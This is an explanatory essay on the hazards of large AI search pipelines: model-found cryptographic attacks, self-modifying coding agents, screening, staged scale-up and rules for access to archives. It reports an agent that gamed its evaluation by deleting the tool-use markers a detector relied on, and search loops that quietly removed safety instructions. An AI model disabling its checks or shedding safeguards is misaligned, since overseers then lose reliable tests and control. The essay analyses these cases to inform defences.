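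Some results are both useful and dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature method. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Several copies of the model worked on it for about 60 hours with occasional guidance from a researcher, and the work cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

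The model also found a way to attack a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster than before. The weakened form has only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attack does not break the full version.

The researchers were looking for attacks to test the two methods, so this was neither misuse nor an accident. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the finding helped its designers and harmed no one. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that the designers withdrew HAWK and takes this as a sign that the evaluation process works. If HAWK had already been protecting people's data, attackers could have used the same mathematics until everyone replaced it. Screening for hazards therefore has to cover where a result applies as well as what it contains.

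A pipeline can also hold a result for weeks before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The model produced the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish. If a team restricts access only after confirming that an attack works, an unconfirmed one could circulate in the meantime. It is safer to restrict access as soon as a candidate looks plausible and relax the restriction if the candidate turns out to be wrong.

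### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the cases so far, the pipeline stayed the same while its candidates changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are new versions of the agent that proposes them. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

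The pipeline starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round:

1. The pipeline picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits its own code to make the improvement, which creates a new agent.
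4. The pipeline tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well, and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. Both used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents had written themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. When the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's code solved 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original code.

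Zhang and colleagues ran their pipeline in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They saw no harmful behaviour in the main experiments. In a separate experiment, they used the pipeline to try to fix a fault in which the model's output reported tool use that had not happened. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it actually used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change, without fixing the fault. The best legitimate solution scored 1.67 out of 2, so keeping only the top scorer would have selected the agent that had disabled the detector.

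*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents can edit all their code, the parts that keep them safe are no more protected than the rest, so a search will remove those parts if doing so raises the score.

### How safeguards disappear unnoticed

A search can also remove safeguards without causing visible harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose instructions contained four overlapping safeguards. In one of their two test settings, the danger was that an agent would use another person's login details. As long as one effective safeguard remained, deleting another made almost no difference to behaviour, so tests of the new version found nothing wrong.

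Researchers ran 411 improvement loops, mostly controlled experiments in which each round proposed deleting one safeguard. In one loop, the pipeline accepted three deletions, and none of the harm tests in any batch detected a problem. The final version misused login details in 2.5 per cent of runs with the model used in the loop, but in 57.5 per cent with a weaker one. A company that switched to a cheaper, weaker model could therefore expose the effects of the missing safeguards.

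Better performance tests sometimes made the loss of safeguards more likely. When a safeguard slowed the agent's work, removing it improved the score, and a larger test was more likely to detect the improvement. At one level of slowdown, all six loops that tested changes on 20 tasks kept the safeguard, while all six that used 40 tasks lost it. Two remedies worked: making the safety text impossible to edit, and testing how each new version behaves with one safeguard switched off at a time.

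Proposed deletions were far more frequent in these experiments than they would be in an ordinary search, but evidence from other systems supports the same conclusion. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe tasks completed by one self-improving computer-use agent rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent.

Later systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that chose which agents to develop. Agents in its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), can also edit the way they produce improvements. The researchers warn that isolation and similar safeguards may become strained or unworkable as such systems grow more capable. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes the added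 risk that an agent may choose its own underlying model. What looks like a routine change of settings could then make the agent far more capable, or less likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Does search create the danger or reveal it?

When a long search produces a dangerous result, it may only be revealing an ability the generator already had. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support for this view, since its developers accept that the underlying model limits what its agents can do, and so do the cryptographic findings. Mythos Preview at first would not work on AES because it considered an improvement impossible, but it succeeded after researchers told it to look for new ideas. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes on a benchmark of attacks on ciphers, so skill at such attacks was not confined to one lucky search.

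An ability that appears once in billions of attempts is of little practical use until something makes it likely. Suppose a result takes five successive improvements, and each attempt at one has a 1 per cent chance of success. A generator that attempts all five at once will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. A pipeline that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 500 attempts on average. This works only if the evaluator rewards every step, as many do.

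The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides a direct comparison. Its progress soon slowed when its developers used the same model but kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed. Ofria's organisms changed through random mutations, which contain no hidden knowledge of how to pass a test, so their ability to pass it came from selection.

Both accounts can be true of the same run, but the difference affects what to test. Because selection can combine many small steps, a safety test has to cover the whole pipeline, including its archive, tools and evaluator, at close to the planned scale. Thoroughly testing the generator alone would be enough only if everything came from it.

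### The arithmetic of rare results

Even without selection, scale makes rare results likely. The formula used earlier for the chance of at least one success also gives the chance that a run contains at least one dangerous candidate, if the candidates are independent:

| Chance per candidate | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
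| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Checking a random sample does little to rule out such results. As with the random audits described earlier, 300 clean checks are still consistent with a rate of about 1 per cent, or about 100 dangerous candidates in a run of 10,000. If the run contains exactly one, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean checks, three times as many as there are candidates. Comparing versions of an agent is hard for the same reason. According to calculations by So and colleagues, it takes about 200 side-by-side tests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a new harm that occurs in 0.8 per cent of cases.

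Candidates in a real run are rarely independent. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is dangerous. A run of 10,000 independent candidates then has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous idea. If the run instead consists of 1,000 ideas with ten near-copies each, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but any dangerous idea will appear ten times. Selection can also raise the rate of dangerous candidates during a run, so finding none in the first hour is only weak evidence about the last hour.

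### Limits and hazard checks

Given the arithmetic, limiting what the generator can do is better than looking for single dangerous cases, because it prevents whole classes of danger. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another self-modifying agent with such limits. The agents run in isolated containers without network access and can read the host computer's files but not change them. The researchers call for a fresh safety review before anyone uses the agents more widely. They did not audit the evolved agents for safety, so safety depends mostly on the isolation.

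Limits also exclude useful candidates, and they do little about results that are dangerous for the information they contain. The design of a poison is just as dangerous once someone reads it, even if it was produced on an isolated computer. For such results, an automatic screen has to check every candidate. Suppose a screen catches 95 per cent of dangerous candidates and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. In a run of 10,000 candidates, one of them dangerous, it raises about 100 false alarms. A person spending five minutes on each can review them all in about eight hours.

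The screen has to include rejected candidates. If a pipeline keeps 10 candidates out of 10,000 and the score is unrelated to danger, about 99.9 per cent of the dangerous ones will be among the rejects. In drug design the share is even higher, because the pipeline rejects molecules for being toxic, and its list of rejects may be the most hazardous file it produces.

The program that deleted the answer files did so while the evaluator was running it, so a check after scoring would have come too late. Code needs to be isolated before its first run, and molecules need to be screened before anyone makes them.

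A screen can only detect hazards that its designers anticipated. The OPCW report says that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, so checking molecules against an official list is not enough. A model that predicts hazards can catch some of the unlisted ones, but its errors will matter most for molecules unlike any in its training data.

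### Increasing the scale in stages

A team can start with 1,000 candidates, check them all, and move to 10,000 only if it finds nothing dangerous. A clean first stage does not prove that the larger run is safe, because the true rate of dangerous candidates could still be 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 30 in the next stage. But starting small lets the team learn what the pipeline's failures look like and stop before it has produced many dangerous results. The team should also grant new permissions, such as network or laboratory access, one at a time, so that it can tell which one caused a problem.

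A stopping rule is easier to follow if the team writes it before the run, when nobody has a promising result to protect. One rule might end the run as soon as a person confirms a serious hazard, and another could pause it when flags become unusually common. With the screen described above, a batch of 1,000 safe candidates produces about ten flags on average, and fewer than one such batch in 500 produces more than 20. Pausing at 21 flags would therefore rarely cause a false alarm. The team needs both rules because the pause rule would miss a lone dangerous candidate.

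For self-modifying agents, a third rule should stop the run when a new version changes its logging, safety instructions or permissions, even if its behaviour looks normal. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a component that the agents cannot edit and that can halt the rest of the system. The person who decides whether to restart the run should not have a project that depends on the decision.

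### Who may see the archive

Overseers need a complete search log, but that log may contain every dangerous candidate and its score. One compromise is to publish the method, the number of candidates and the winning candidate, but let only a few named reviewers open the full log and record each time they do. The most hazardous entries can be encrypted separately or, if nobody needs them, deleted. Deletion makes a later audit less complete, so the log should at least record how many entries were deleted and why.

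Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July, after sharing advance copies with the US government and industry partners. That order gives the people who can fix a problem time to start before it becomes public. Anthropic says that how researchers should handle a flaw that immediately affects systems in use is still an open question, and that answering it will require academia, government and industry.

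Urbina and colleagues also left details out of their paper, and the editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins has since asked whether the work should have been published, or even done. The publicity led to talks with governments and international bodies, but it also let people know that the method works. Ekins now recommends weighing benefits against risks before such a project starts. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* similarly argues for reviewing biological AI models before anyone builds them, because the same model can be used for medicine or to help make a virus more dangerous.

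### Rules that apply

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that the OPCW oversees, forbids its member states to develop chemical weapons by any method, and they have to apply the ban to people and companies under their control. It does not set out how a company should run a drug-design pipeline. The OPCW report discusses three possible measures for vendors of chemical design software:

- checking who users are and, where appropriate, what they intend to do
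- blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals
- testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

It also recommends a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or sensitive requests through anonymous accounts. It cites draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that also emphasises spotting high-risk user behaviour early. No vendor has to follow these recommendations.

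Most of these measures are designed to catch people who misuse a tool. They would be less likely to catch a dangerous result that an approved user produces by accident, because the account is genuine and the requests look normal. The team running the pipeline has to look for such results itself.
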